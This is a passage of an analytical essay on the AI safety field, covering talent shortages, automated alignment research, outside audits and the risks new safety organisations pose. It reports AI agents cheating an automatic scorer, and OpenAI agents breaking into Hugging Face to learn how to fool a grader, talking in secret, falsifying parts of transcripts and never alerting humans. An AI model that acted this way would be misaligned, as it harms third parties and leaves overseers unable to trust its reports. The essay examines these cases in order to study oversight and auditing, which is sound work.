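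Applicants and employers can therefore both complain of a shortage. Posts for generalists often attract hundreds of applications, but almost none meet the employer's expectations. Many fellowships leave places empty despite their tiny acceptance rates, so their organisers evidently don't think most of the people they reject are good enough. The organisers may be wrong about some of those applicants, but Hobbhahn's factor of 20 looks too high as a measure of the people someone could usefully hire today. He assumed those people would get decent mentors, and employers say they lack mentors.

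Coefficient Giving now says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, the reverse of the problem Hobbhahn saw. Both can be true if the projects need experienced people and most applicants are beginners.

The evidence for all this is thinner than the number of publications suggests. 80,000 Hours and MATS both rely on Ryan Kidd's view of the field, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* relies heavily on MATS. The review's author had been in the field for four months and asked readers to report mistakes. The review found no solid evidence that there are too few founders. Its author guesses that at most a few dozen organisations start each year and that perhaps only a few have much impact. Incubators, which help founders get started, haven't published anything about whether they struggle to find good founders.

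### If AI systems do the research

The newest objection is that AI systems will soon do much of the work Hobbhahn wanted to hire people for. In April 2026 Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described AI agents that did better than human researchers on one open problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In August a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), tested whether agents could find training methods that make other models behave better.

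The researchers chose ten failures that existing tests can measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). For each failure, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour and received a score from a separate program. It could then see what the other agents had tried and submit an improved method.

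The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, has closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of the fractions closed. That mean is zero if any fraction is zero, so the agents couldn't succeed by improving on one test and ignoring the rest. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

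Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on each of the ten failures. For every failure, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues then asked 28 researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the six researchers who worked on it averaged 20%.

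The contest was unequal, and Anthropic says it doesn't regard the result as a direct comparison. The researchers had to submit their ideas without trying them out, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. A researcher who could have run the method once might have noticed the problem and fixed it. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and Chen and colleagues add that the 28 researchers may not represent the strongest in the field.

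A second comparison is more worrying for human researchers. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas, let the agents improve on them, and compared the results with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Starting from the human ideas made no difference to the results. The agents could read the same published literature in both cases, so they did use human research, but they didn't need an experienced person to tell them where to begin.

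Each agent also cost only about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the cost of renting the processors on which they trained the models. A researcher who spent the full eight hours on one idea cost $1,200.

The study's main limit, stated in the paper's title, is that it covers only "well-characterized" failures, for which someone had already built good tests. A version on Anthropic's website left this limit out of its title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the most important parts of alignment research lack such tests. Somebody has to decide whether good results on a test mean that a model will be safe in use, and how much confidence to place in many studies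 that may share the same mistake. Human judgement on such questions is unreliable, so agents that learn from human approval may produce errors that reviewers are especially likely to miss.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at UK AISI, present an argument rather than an experiment. But Chen and colleagues found a mild version of the problem even on measurable tasks. They caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from these attempts. Another copy of Claude, acting as a monitor, caught the cheating, but they warn that a more determined agent might manipulate the tests themselves.

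It is less clear whether agents will start research on neglected questions. Left alone, they mostly refined well-known methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used variants of one published technique. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that an AI judge rated as novel, the winning methods for two failures scored higher for novelty than the human ideas. In a broader test of behaviour, one of these methods did much better and the other did worse. But in both cases, people had already chosen the problem and the measure of success.

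If these results hold up elsewhere, junior researchers whose main skill is running experiments on an established agenda will lose the most. Hobbhahn's suggestion that new groups begin by extending other people's work will become less attractive, since agents can do much of that for the price of a few days' computing. Computing power will become more valuable because organisations can use it to test more ideas without hiring anyone, which will favour those with large budgets, whether old or new.

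Judgement becomes more valuable too. Someone has to notice a failure that no test covers, build a test for it and decide whether to believe the agents' results. Teichman's interviewees had already seen this in programming, where senior engineers spotted bad AI-written code and juniors often accepted it. They expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years. That would worsen the shortage of mentors in the long run, because today's senior researchers learned their judgement by doing work that employers may now give to agents.

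## The argument from independence

There would be a case for independent organisations even if Anthropic and OpenAI hired every able applicant. A company that sells AI models has commercial reasons to understate their risks or delay bad news. Outsiders can correct this if they see enough of the evidence. Some useful research also fits no developer's plans, so outsiders have to do it.

Miles Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI before he founded AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) quotes his complaint that nobody forces AI companies to work with outside experts and that the companies "kind of write their own rules". The companies publish many of their own safety test results, but customers and governments have to take these on trust. A worrying result can delay a launch and help a competitor, which puts some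 pressure on the people who report it even if nobody asks them to lie.

Commercial pressure sometimes favours looking for bad news early over staying silent. If a developer sells shares to the public and an accident later brings down the price, Kahn notes, investors could sue it for not hiring auditors.

An honest company can also miss bad news. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams had noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. The managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't grasp what this meant. OpenAI didn't learn that its own agents were responsible until about a week after the attack. None of this suggests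 a cover-up, but an outside examiner who asked every team the same questions might have connected what they knew.

The claim that some research fits no company's plans is true of fairly few topics. One is comparison between developers: METR could test internal models at four rival companies in 2026, and none of them would have let one of the others do it. Another is the standard for a good audit, because a developer is tempted to write a standard that it already meets. But developers have plenty of reasons to study interpretability, or ways to stop models from cheating on tests, so a new organisation that works on those topics needs a justification other than independence.

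### What developers can do that outsiders can't

Developers hold the models, most of the computing power and much of the expertise. Their safety staff can see a problem before a model is released and can change the model. An outside group could only have recommended the steps OpenAI took after the Hugging Face incident, when it locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed its largest training runs, tightened the isolation of its test environments and put more computing power into monitoring its agents' reasoning.

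OpenAI also searched the records of a training run that had contributed to the model, which outsiders could not do. It found that severe forms of unauthorised communication between agents had become more common as training went on, which is a lead on how to prevent the behaviour.

All this is a strong reason for developers to do most of the work of making their own models safe, but a weaker reason for them alone to judge whether they have succeeded. Judging success, however, takes many of the same resources: the model, the records, the computing power, and staff who can explain the records. An independent examiner has to borrow these from the company it is examining.

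### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July 2026. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. A week later, METR publicly described what an independent investigation of such an incident should involve, and on 29 July it and OpenAI agreed to an investigation. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked for it.

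Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research carried out the investigation. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes their working conditions in unusual detail. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models.

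The extra days came about because the investigators tested their own evidence. On the first visit, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, then about 200 more. They asked how complete this collection was and wrote in their draft that they couldn't draw confident conclusions from it. On the second visit, they randomly sampled messages between agents and searched the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. They found the sender for only three of 15 messages about the attack. METR says OpenAI then repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

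OpenAI had earlier said that a fuller collection would take too long to put together, but it produced one after this result. On the third visit, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts. They repeated the test and matched all but one of 100 messages to an agent in the collection.

So outsiders can check a developer's evidence, and a simple method was enough to expose a large gap in it. But OpenAI could have refused the third visit. If it had, the investigators would have had to publish a report based on less than a third of the record, with a warning that many readers would have skipped.

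They declared several other limits:

- **Scope.** They answered seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had added. OpenAI also chose the dates, which ended on 13 July, although its agents went on attacking its own systems until 19 July. Whether its safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned fixes were any good was out of scope.
- **Access to the model.** They couldn't run the model mainly responsible. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either.
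- **Publication.** OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general terms of the investigation. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version of the report had more than 100. The investigators state that OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those the text points out.
- **Dependence on AI.** The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators couldn't rule out that they had lied.

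OpenAI's own 37-page report, published on the same day in August, covers a longer period and includes more about causes and remedies. The 91-page outside report adds a detailed account of what the agents did and why. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

The investigators and OpenAI disagreed mainly about why the agents broke into Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI (2026) had said they did it to get the solutions to a test. The investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers, and that they broke in mostly to learn how to fool the automatic scorer into accepting answers they had obtained by cheating. In its August account, OpenAI also describes the agents' concern about the scorer, but still calls looking up solutions online a main cause of the incident.

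A company that thinks its agents wanted the answers will hide the answers better. If the agents were instead trying to deceive the scorer, the company should also ask whether it can trust its own records, because the investigators found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators also found at most six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did.

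OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the outsiders' assessment informed OpenAI's own analysis. The report may therefore include some of their work, which makes it hard to say exactly how much they contributed. But they did give readers evidence that OpenAI left out. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, complains that OpenAI's report has almost no verbatim model reasoning, unlike METR's.

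The case is encouraging for the argument from independence, but it was an easy test. OpenAI had already admitted responsibility, invited the investigators in and answered their questions, so the case provides little evidence of what outsiders would find at a company that wanted to hide something.

### AVERI and the four levels of assurance

AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, wants regular audits of whole companies, which would cover more than an investigation of a single accident. Brundage launched it publicly in January 2026, and in *The Launch of AVERI* he describes it as a think tank trying to make outside auditing "effective and universal". It works on standards for audits and on policies that would lead companies to accept them. It doesn't plan to do audits itself, and expects accounting firms, testing companies and start-ups to do them.

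At its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years. The full budget comes to about $460,000 per person per year, covering salaries and all other costs. Kahn lists Coefficient Giving among the donors, along with Halcyon Futures, Fathom, the former Y Combinator president Geoff Ralston and the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer. The insurer is writing standards for AI and wants auditors to check whether companies meet them, so it has a business interest in AVERI's success.

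AVERI's donors from frontier developers are current and former employees, none of them executives. Brundage sees them as allies who "know where the bodies are buried". That is plausible, since an employee who worries about safety can do little about it alone. But many such employees own shares in their company, and a reader of AVERI's recommendations can't tell whether a donor wanted strict audits or ones their company would find tolerable. The risk from such donations is smaller for a think tank than it would be for an auditor, because anyone can judge a proposed standard on its merits, while outsiders can't check a confidential audit.

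Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can support. They recommend Level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general. It involves some outside testing with limited access, much like the evaluations developers already commission. Level 4 would be "treaty grade", reliable enough for governments that distrust each other to base an agreement on it. Access and thoroughness increase at each level, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, a news article about AVERI.

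The levels are useful because "independently tested" can describe anything from an afternoon spent sending questions to a finished model to months spent reading a company's internal records. A buyer or regulator who asks for a particular level would know what kind of testing to expect.

Besides models, the proposed audits also cover how a company uses AI systems internally, protects them from theft and makes decisions about safety. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss one reason for this, the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. An AI company could likewise prepare a model for its evaluation, and a model might behave better when it detects a test. Auditors who can see how the company trains and uses its models have a better chance of noticing either.

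By these standards, the investigation at OpenAI was deep but narrow. The investigators read raw reasoning that ordinary evaluators never see, but they had agreed not to judge the company's safeguards, and judging those would be a large part of an audit.

### Laws and promises that create demand for examiners

Until 2026, American developers could choose not to have outside examiners. Illinois changed this in July with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). The act goes beyond the laws of California and New York by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026).

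Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a shift from companies reporting on themselves to outsiders verifying what they report. A developer has to publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks, which according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) must cover such things as cybersecurity and the company's internal use of its models. The audits may not verify very much, though, because the developer writes this framework itself, and an auditor could truthfully confirm that a company had followed its framework even if the commitments in it were weak.

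Not all large developers have fought these laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the three states' shared approach as the basis for a national standard. A company that operates everywhere may prefer one audit to many different rules, and may expect to pass that audit.

California has focused on who is fit to audit AI companies. On 9 September 2026 its governor signed SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), which requires a state agency to set out by 1 January 2028 how an auditor can gain or lose designation as an "independent verification organisation". The agency must consider whether the auditor has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the company it assesses. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, says in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark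 Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that California is taking the lead because Washington is "unable or unwilling" to. The governor also signed AB 1405 that day, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, according to CIO Dive.

SB 813 states that developers don't have to hire one of these organisations, but it gives them a mild incentive to do so. If someone sues over harm that an AI system caused, the court can take into account an audit of the system under the state's standards, although the audit doesn't settle the case.

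The two states' laws could complement each other, since Illinois will need trustworthy auditors and California plans to identify some. But California's deadline for publishing its criteria is the day the Illinois audits become compulsory, so developers may have to choose their first auditors before California has approved any.

Companies have also promised outside scrutiny. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for them in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI pledged to do the same. Later that month six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for an external auditor, but the Associated Press describes the accord as voluntary.

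An embedded evaluator could learn much more than one visiting for six days, but it could also become friendly with its hosts and reluctant to embarrass them. More importantly, nobody can enforce a developer's promises to an evaluator. OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team lasted less than a year, and a developer under commercial pressure could drop an evaluator just as quickly.

### Whether enough qualified examiners exist

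Examiners need both technical knowledge of AI and experience with audits or governance. Kahn reports that few people have both, and that the companies they would audit often hire them away with lucrative offers. Brundage thinks teams can solve this by combining people from an accounting firm, a company that tests computer security, a safety nonprofit and perhaps a university.

A rough calculation shows how tight the supply is. Suppose six developers each need a full audit every year, and each audit takes ten people six months. These numbers are invented, but they are not excessive for companies with thousands of employees. The audits would occupy 30 people full time, about as many as METR's whole staff in McAleese's 2025 count. The investigation at OpenAI took three experienced people four weeks, on and off, and it covered only seven questions about one incident.

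Accounting and security firms can staff some of the audit work, because they already know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures or protects its systems from theft. Fewer people can judge a developer's evidence that a model is safe, and existing safety organisations badly want to hire them too. If a law makes audits compulsory before there are enough of these people, it may mainly produce audits of paperwork.

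AI agents can make a small team faster, but somebody has to pay for them and check their work. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on Senator McNerney's website, connects SB 813 with the $400,000 of credits that the Hugging Face investigation used in six days. Few small auditors could afford that. The investigators' experience with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that agents don't yet replace scarce researchers. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which three people then had to check as best they could.

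The shortage is a good argument for training examiners now, and perhaps for creating new organisations to employ them. It doesn't show that a new nonprofit is better placed to train them than METR or an accounting firm with a specialist team.

### Losing access

An evaluator that needs a developer's permission has to consider whether it will be invited back. In a footnote to its report on the incident, METR says that it depends on good relationships with companies and was "consciously aware" that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. This affected some of its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its substantive conclusions, and the report is unflattering to OpenAI. But readers can't know which sentences would have been different if OpenAI had been unable to refuse METR access.

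The concern is partly for the public interest. If investigators punish the one company that cooperates, the others will refuse access, and the public will know less. Platformer points out that OpenAI didn't have to release this much detail. As long as access is voluntary, some tact may produce more information over time than complete candour would.

Guaranteed access would remove the dilemma. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour. At OpenAI the investigators eventually got nearly complete transcripts and interviewed nine researchers, but they couldn't run the main model, and how the behaviour arose in training was out of scope.

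Common Dreams reports a stronger proposal from two writers, Arnold and Llerena. They want a federal agency that could demand documents and testimony after a serious AI incident, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. The agency would work with outside experts such as METR. Employees may speak less freely to an investigator with legal powers than OpenAI's staff did to the visitors from METR and Redwood. That drawback seems acceptable for serious incidents, because a company with something to hide wouldn't have invited anyone. Routine research could remain voluntary.

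### Hoping to work for the developer

An examiner who wants a future job at OpenAI has a reason to be lenient when evaluating the company, and rules about fees or access don't remove that incentive. California's criteria mention financial relationships and operational dependence, but SB 813 doesn't explicitly mention later jobs, so the state agency will have to decide whether the prospect of one counts as a conflict of interest.

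Waiting periods are the obvious remedy for conflicts of interest when people move between auditors and developers, and Brundage and colleagues recommend them in both directions. They make more sense for people who leave an auditor for a developer than for the reverse. Former employees of a developer know its weak points, and Brundage's own career is an example of how useful that knowledge can be. Outside organisations gain a lot from hiring these people if they sell their shares or stay out of audits of their old company.

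A waiting period also makes the shortage of examiners worse. Few talented researchers in their twenties will take an auditing job if it shuts them out of the best-paid employers in their field for a year or two afterwards. An auditor could offer higher salaries or pay people during the wait, but this would raise the price of every audit. A cheaper compromise is to apply the rule only to the people who sign off on the conclusions, and to disclose the job moves of everyone else.

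### Taking money from the company under examination

METR relies on donors instead of charging fees, so it can only do as many examinations as philanthropists will pay for. Annual audits of every large developer will almost certainly need money from the developers themselves. GovBuddy's text of SB 813 shows that California accepts this. A designated organisation may charge market rates to the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result.

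This rules out the crudest kind of bribe, but the auditor still wants the client to hire it again next year. Brundage and colleagues saw this weakness in the auditors of Enron and Wirecard. The Illinois law has the same problem, because each developer hires its own auditor.

Free credits threaten METR's independence less than a fee would. METR can't pay salaries with them, so they give it little reason to please OpenAI. But the company that provides them decides how thoroughly an examiner can investigate. During the investigation OpenAI raised the limit on METR's use of its models tenfold, from 40 million to 400 million tokens (fragments of text) a minute, but it could just as easily have left the limit unchanged.

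Pooled fees would deal with both. Every developer would pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to its spending on computing power, and a regulator or independent board would choose and pay the examiners. A developer then couldn't dismiss an examiner for an unwelcome report, and the fund could buy computing power from someone else. The developers would have a strong interest in who sat on the board, so its members would need protection too. The examiners would also need a right of access, which the fund alone wouldn't give them.

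How many evaluators the field should want depends partly on who chooses them. If developers choose, a dozen competing evaluators could make matters worse, since a company can hire the most lenient. Several evaluators are clearly better than one if a board assigns them, because they can repeat each other's work and a developer that falls out with METR would still have to give another evaluator access.

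## Whether new organisations can do harm

A new safety organisation that fails wastes some money and a year or two of its founders' time. Some critics worry more about organisations that thrive but make the world more dangerous. They might speed up AI development, train people who then work on it, or publish something that other groups had sensibly withheld.

### From safety project to leading developer

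Safety work sometimes makes AI systems more powerful or speeds their development, an effect known as capability spillover. In the extreme case, an organisation founded in the name of safety becomes a leading developer. The usual examples are OpenAI and Anthropic.

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to build safe AI and spread its benefits widely. Two years later Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a grant of $30 million over three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. In *OpenAI general support* (2017), Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected more from this partnership than from the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research and policy analysis. Open Philanthropy also thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than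 organisations that worked only on reducing risk.

That prediction looks correct today. Open Philanthropy knew that most of OpenAI's work went into advancing the state of the art. It funded OpenAI in the hope of steering it, but its assumption that one donor's board seat would be enough was doubtful.

People still argue about whether the grant made a difference. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone who had reread the correspondence and talked to Karnofsky put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". They thought OpenAI would more likely have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit company before 2019, or that its first donors would have given more.

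Another participant compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract a huge investment. An extra $30 million would give a lab with no other money a 26% chance of success. It would raise the chance from 63% to 73% for a lab that could already afford 100 draws, and add almost nothing for one that could afford 1,000. OpenAI's original donors had promised up to $1 billion, so the grant mattered little if OpenAI could have collected that money. The first participant thought the analogy was bad because, as a board member of another AI lab, they had seen investors pay for an exciting story and a few smaller milestones.

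Anthropic is harder to judge. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, including Dario Amodei, who had advised Open Philanthropy at the time of the OpenAI grant. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round that year. Forbes India estimates that the stake was worth $500 million by November 2025. By then, Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle to direct any large profit to philanthropy and avoid suspicion of a conflict of interest.

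Anthropic has a large safety staff and studies risks that smaller organisations couldn't afford to study. It also competes with OpenAI, which gives both companies a reason to hurry. Whether Anthropic has made the world safer depends on what other developers would have done without it, which nobody can observe. But a donor can still learn from its example that founders who sincerely fear powerful AI may decide they should build it themselves.

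Newer companies are following the same path with much more money. Well-known AI researchers have left large developers to start research companies called "neolabs". Investors have put $23 billion into 29 of them in two years, according to figures from The Economist cited in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026). The best known is Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in June 2024. It has raised $8 billion and says its only product will be a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI that surpasses people at a wide range of intellectual tasks. It also intends to advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them.

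Donors can learn very little from the word "safe" in a mission statement, since OpenAI's mission had it too. A more useful test is whether the organisation's plan requires it to build a more powerful system than anyone has today. If so, the objection about capability spillover applies in full. But safety donors couldn't have prevented most neolabs by refusing to fund them, because their money comes from commercial investors.

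### Hobbhahn's $50 million threshold

In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn accepted that an organisation might switch from safety work to speeding up AI. But he argued that one with less than about $50 million probably couldn't train a model close to the frontier, so most new groups were harmless in this respect. He also advised funders to choose leaders with a record of caring about safety for the right reasons.

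The figure is out of date, because Redwood Research's latest funding from Coefficient Giving exceeds it, though nobody expects Redwood to compete with OpenAI. The neolabs in The Economist's count have raised an average of nearly $800 million each, and Safe Superintelligence has raised more than a hundred times Redwood's grant. Money raised is only a rough guide to the cost of training a frontier model, but a sensible threshold today is probably at least several hundred million dollars. Hobbhahn's conclusion therefore still holds for ordinary safety nonprofits, even those with unusually large grants.

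His advice about leaders is less reassuring. Open Philanthropy considered OpenAI's leadership "highly value-aligned" in 2017, and was well placed to judge. Amodei and another OpenAI researcher, Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this. Being this close to people helps a funder judge their sincerity, but it also makes it harder to be sceptical of their plans.

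A bigger weakness of a threshold based on training costs is that an organisation can speed up frontier developers without training a frontier model, for instance by selling them something they need.

### Mechanize and the people who leave

Tamay Besiroglu co-founded Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. In April 2025 he announced Mechanize, a company that aimed at "the full automation of the economy". *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reports that two other Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, joined him. *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) describes the company's products, which are simulated workplaces, benchmarks and automatic graders. Developers can use these to make their models better at programming.

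The announcement angered people who had thought of Epoch as an ally. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. One X user thought the news all but confirmed that Epoch's research had been feeding into frontier capability work. Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI* (2025) reports that even one of Epoch's directors complained sarcastically about it. In *Jeroen W's Shortform* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jeroen W feared a repeat of Anthropic's history and asked the founders to explain in writing why they thought the company was low-risk.

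Besiroglu's published defence was mainly about jobs. He argued that automation would raise wages, because people would be more valuable in roles that AI can't fill, and that people also receive rents, dividends and welfare payments. This doesn't address Jeroen W's worry that faster progress would leave less time to make AI safe.

Mechanize soon became valuable to a frontier developer. In early 2026 it reported a funding round of $9.1 million, less than a fifth of Hobbhahn's threshold. By August Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion (Dina, *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, 2026). Google wanted to hire some of the staff and license the technology non-exclusively (Infobae, *Google negocia un acuerdo de USD 1.500 millones con Mechanize*, 2026). The deal went through, and Besiroglu joined Google DeepMind in August, according to his LinkedIn profile (IT之家, *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板*,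 2026).

The price Google paid doesn't show how much Mechanize sped up AI as a whole, because Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic in programming and might have been buying something its rivals already had. The case also doesn't show that Epoch's research did harm, because Besiroglu and his colleagues might have started the same company after working at a university or a bank. But people who can measure what AI can't yet do are well placed to help a developer fix those weaknesses.

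Training programmes have a similar problem. In a comment on a November 2025 post by Ryan Kidd of MATS, someone who had helped MIRI recruit between 2018 and 2020 described the person they had most clearly influenced. This participant in the recruiting workshops had at first seemed uninterested in safety, then decided to work on it, and a few months later left a job outside machine learning to do capabilities work at OpenAI. The commenter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm, but said that recruiters influence whole careers after a few conversations, with very little idea where those careers will lead.

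Hobbhahn suggested that organisations estimate how much their work helps safety and how much it helps capabilities, ask trusted outsiders to check the estimate, and publish the safety results while holding back whatever would mostly help developers. These precautions can work for papers and code, but they can't stop an employee from leaving with what they know.

The risk of harm varies with the kind of work. Groups that build AI agents, training environments or benchmarks produce things that developers want to buy, and interpretability research may reveal how to make models more efficient. For-profit companies in these areas face the most risk, because developers are their richest potential customers. A policy institute or an audit standards body has much less to sell them. People also leave developers, as Miles Brundage did, and independent organisations give them somewhere to go.

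### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose a dozen research groups discover the same way to get around AI models' safeguards against helping with biological weapons. Eleven decide that publishing it would be reckless. The twelfth thinks that openness will help developers fix the flaw, and publishes. The method becomes public even though almost every group judged correctly, because the most optimistic group could publish without the others' agreement. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse.

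The chance of a harmful step rises with the number of groups able to take it. Suppose that each group has a probability p of wrongly deciding to go ahead. It holds back with probability 1 − p, and if the groups make their mistakes independently, all n of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 5%, the probability is about 40% for 10 groups and 97% for 70, which is roughly the number of technical organisations McAleese found in 2025. Both the 5% and the assumption that all 70 would face the same decision are invented. A three-person interpretability team, for example, is unlikely to come across a dangerous biological method.

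The assumption that groups make mistakes independently matters even more. Safety researchers read the same forums, take money from the same funder and often know each other, so they are likely to be wrong about the same things. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 5% however many groups there were, but in that 5% of cases nobody would object.

Shared norms are a better way to reduce the danger. Suppose every group agrees to publish risky work only if an outside reviewer approves. If the group and the reviewer each wrongly approve 5% of the time, independently of each other, the chance of a mistake per group falls from 5% to 0.25%.

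| Number of groups | Each decides alone | Each needs one reviewer's approval | All make the same mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.25% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 70 | 97% | 16% | 5% |

Real reviewers would do worse than this because they share many of the authors' beliefs, and some groups would ignore the rule. A simple norm of asking first could still matter more than whether the field has 40 organisations or 70.

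The formula is also a weaker argument against adding another organisation than it seems, because a secret can only come out once. If 70 groups that decide alone already make a leak 97% likely, a 71st adds about 0.14 percentage points, while the first added five. The curse therefore applies most strongly to secrets that very few people know. But for harms that add up, such as many small contributions to capabilities, each new organisation adds about as much expected harm as the one before.

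Harmful leaks are the biggest risk at organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities, and at any others that see developers' confidential information. Most other organisations rarely hold secrets that would do harm if they leaked. Advocacy groups can also damage the cause for everyone by acting alone, for example if a reckless campaign turns a government against AI safety as a whole.

### Should founders avoid risk?

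The curse also came up in a dispute under Kidd's post, which called for the field to value founders more highly. One commenter argued that AI safety founders should be averse to risk. Venture capitalists like daring founders because an investor can't lose more than the original investment, while the possible gain has no limit, so one success can pay for many failures. In AI safety both the possible harm and the possible good are unlimited, so the commenter thought that backing many risky projects wouldn't necessarily do more good than harm.

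The case for funding many new organisations can depend heavily on whether they can do harm. Suppose an organisation has a 10% chance of doing 100 units of good and otherwise wastes money worth one unit. On average it does 9.1 units of good, so a funder should back as many like it as possible. If it also has a 10% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the average falls to −0.8, and backing more organisations like it makes an overall loss more certain.

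Kidd replied that it is hard to do that much harm. The whole economy is already pushing AI capabilities forward, so a small organisation's accidental contribution changes little. He made exceptions for new frontier AI companies and "toxic" advocacy groups, and thought Mechanize might be another exception.

Kidd is probably right about most of the organisations people propose. A course for civil servants or a small team replicating interpretability papers might be useless, but it is unlikely to do serious damage. His exceptions are important, though, because people can't always spot them early. Epoch looked like a harmless research nonprofit in 2022. A funder can reasonably welcome new groups with odd research ideas but be strict about groups that plan to sell to developers, handle dangerous information or speak for the whole field.

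### Dilution and duplication

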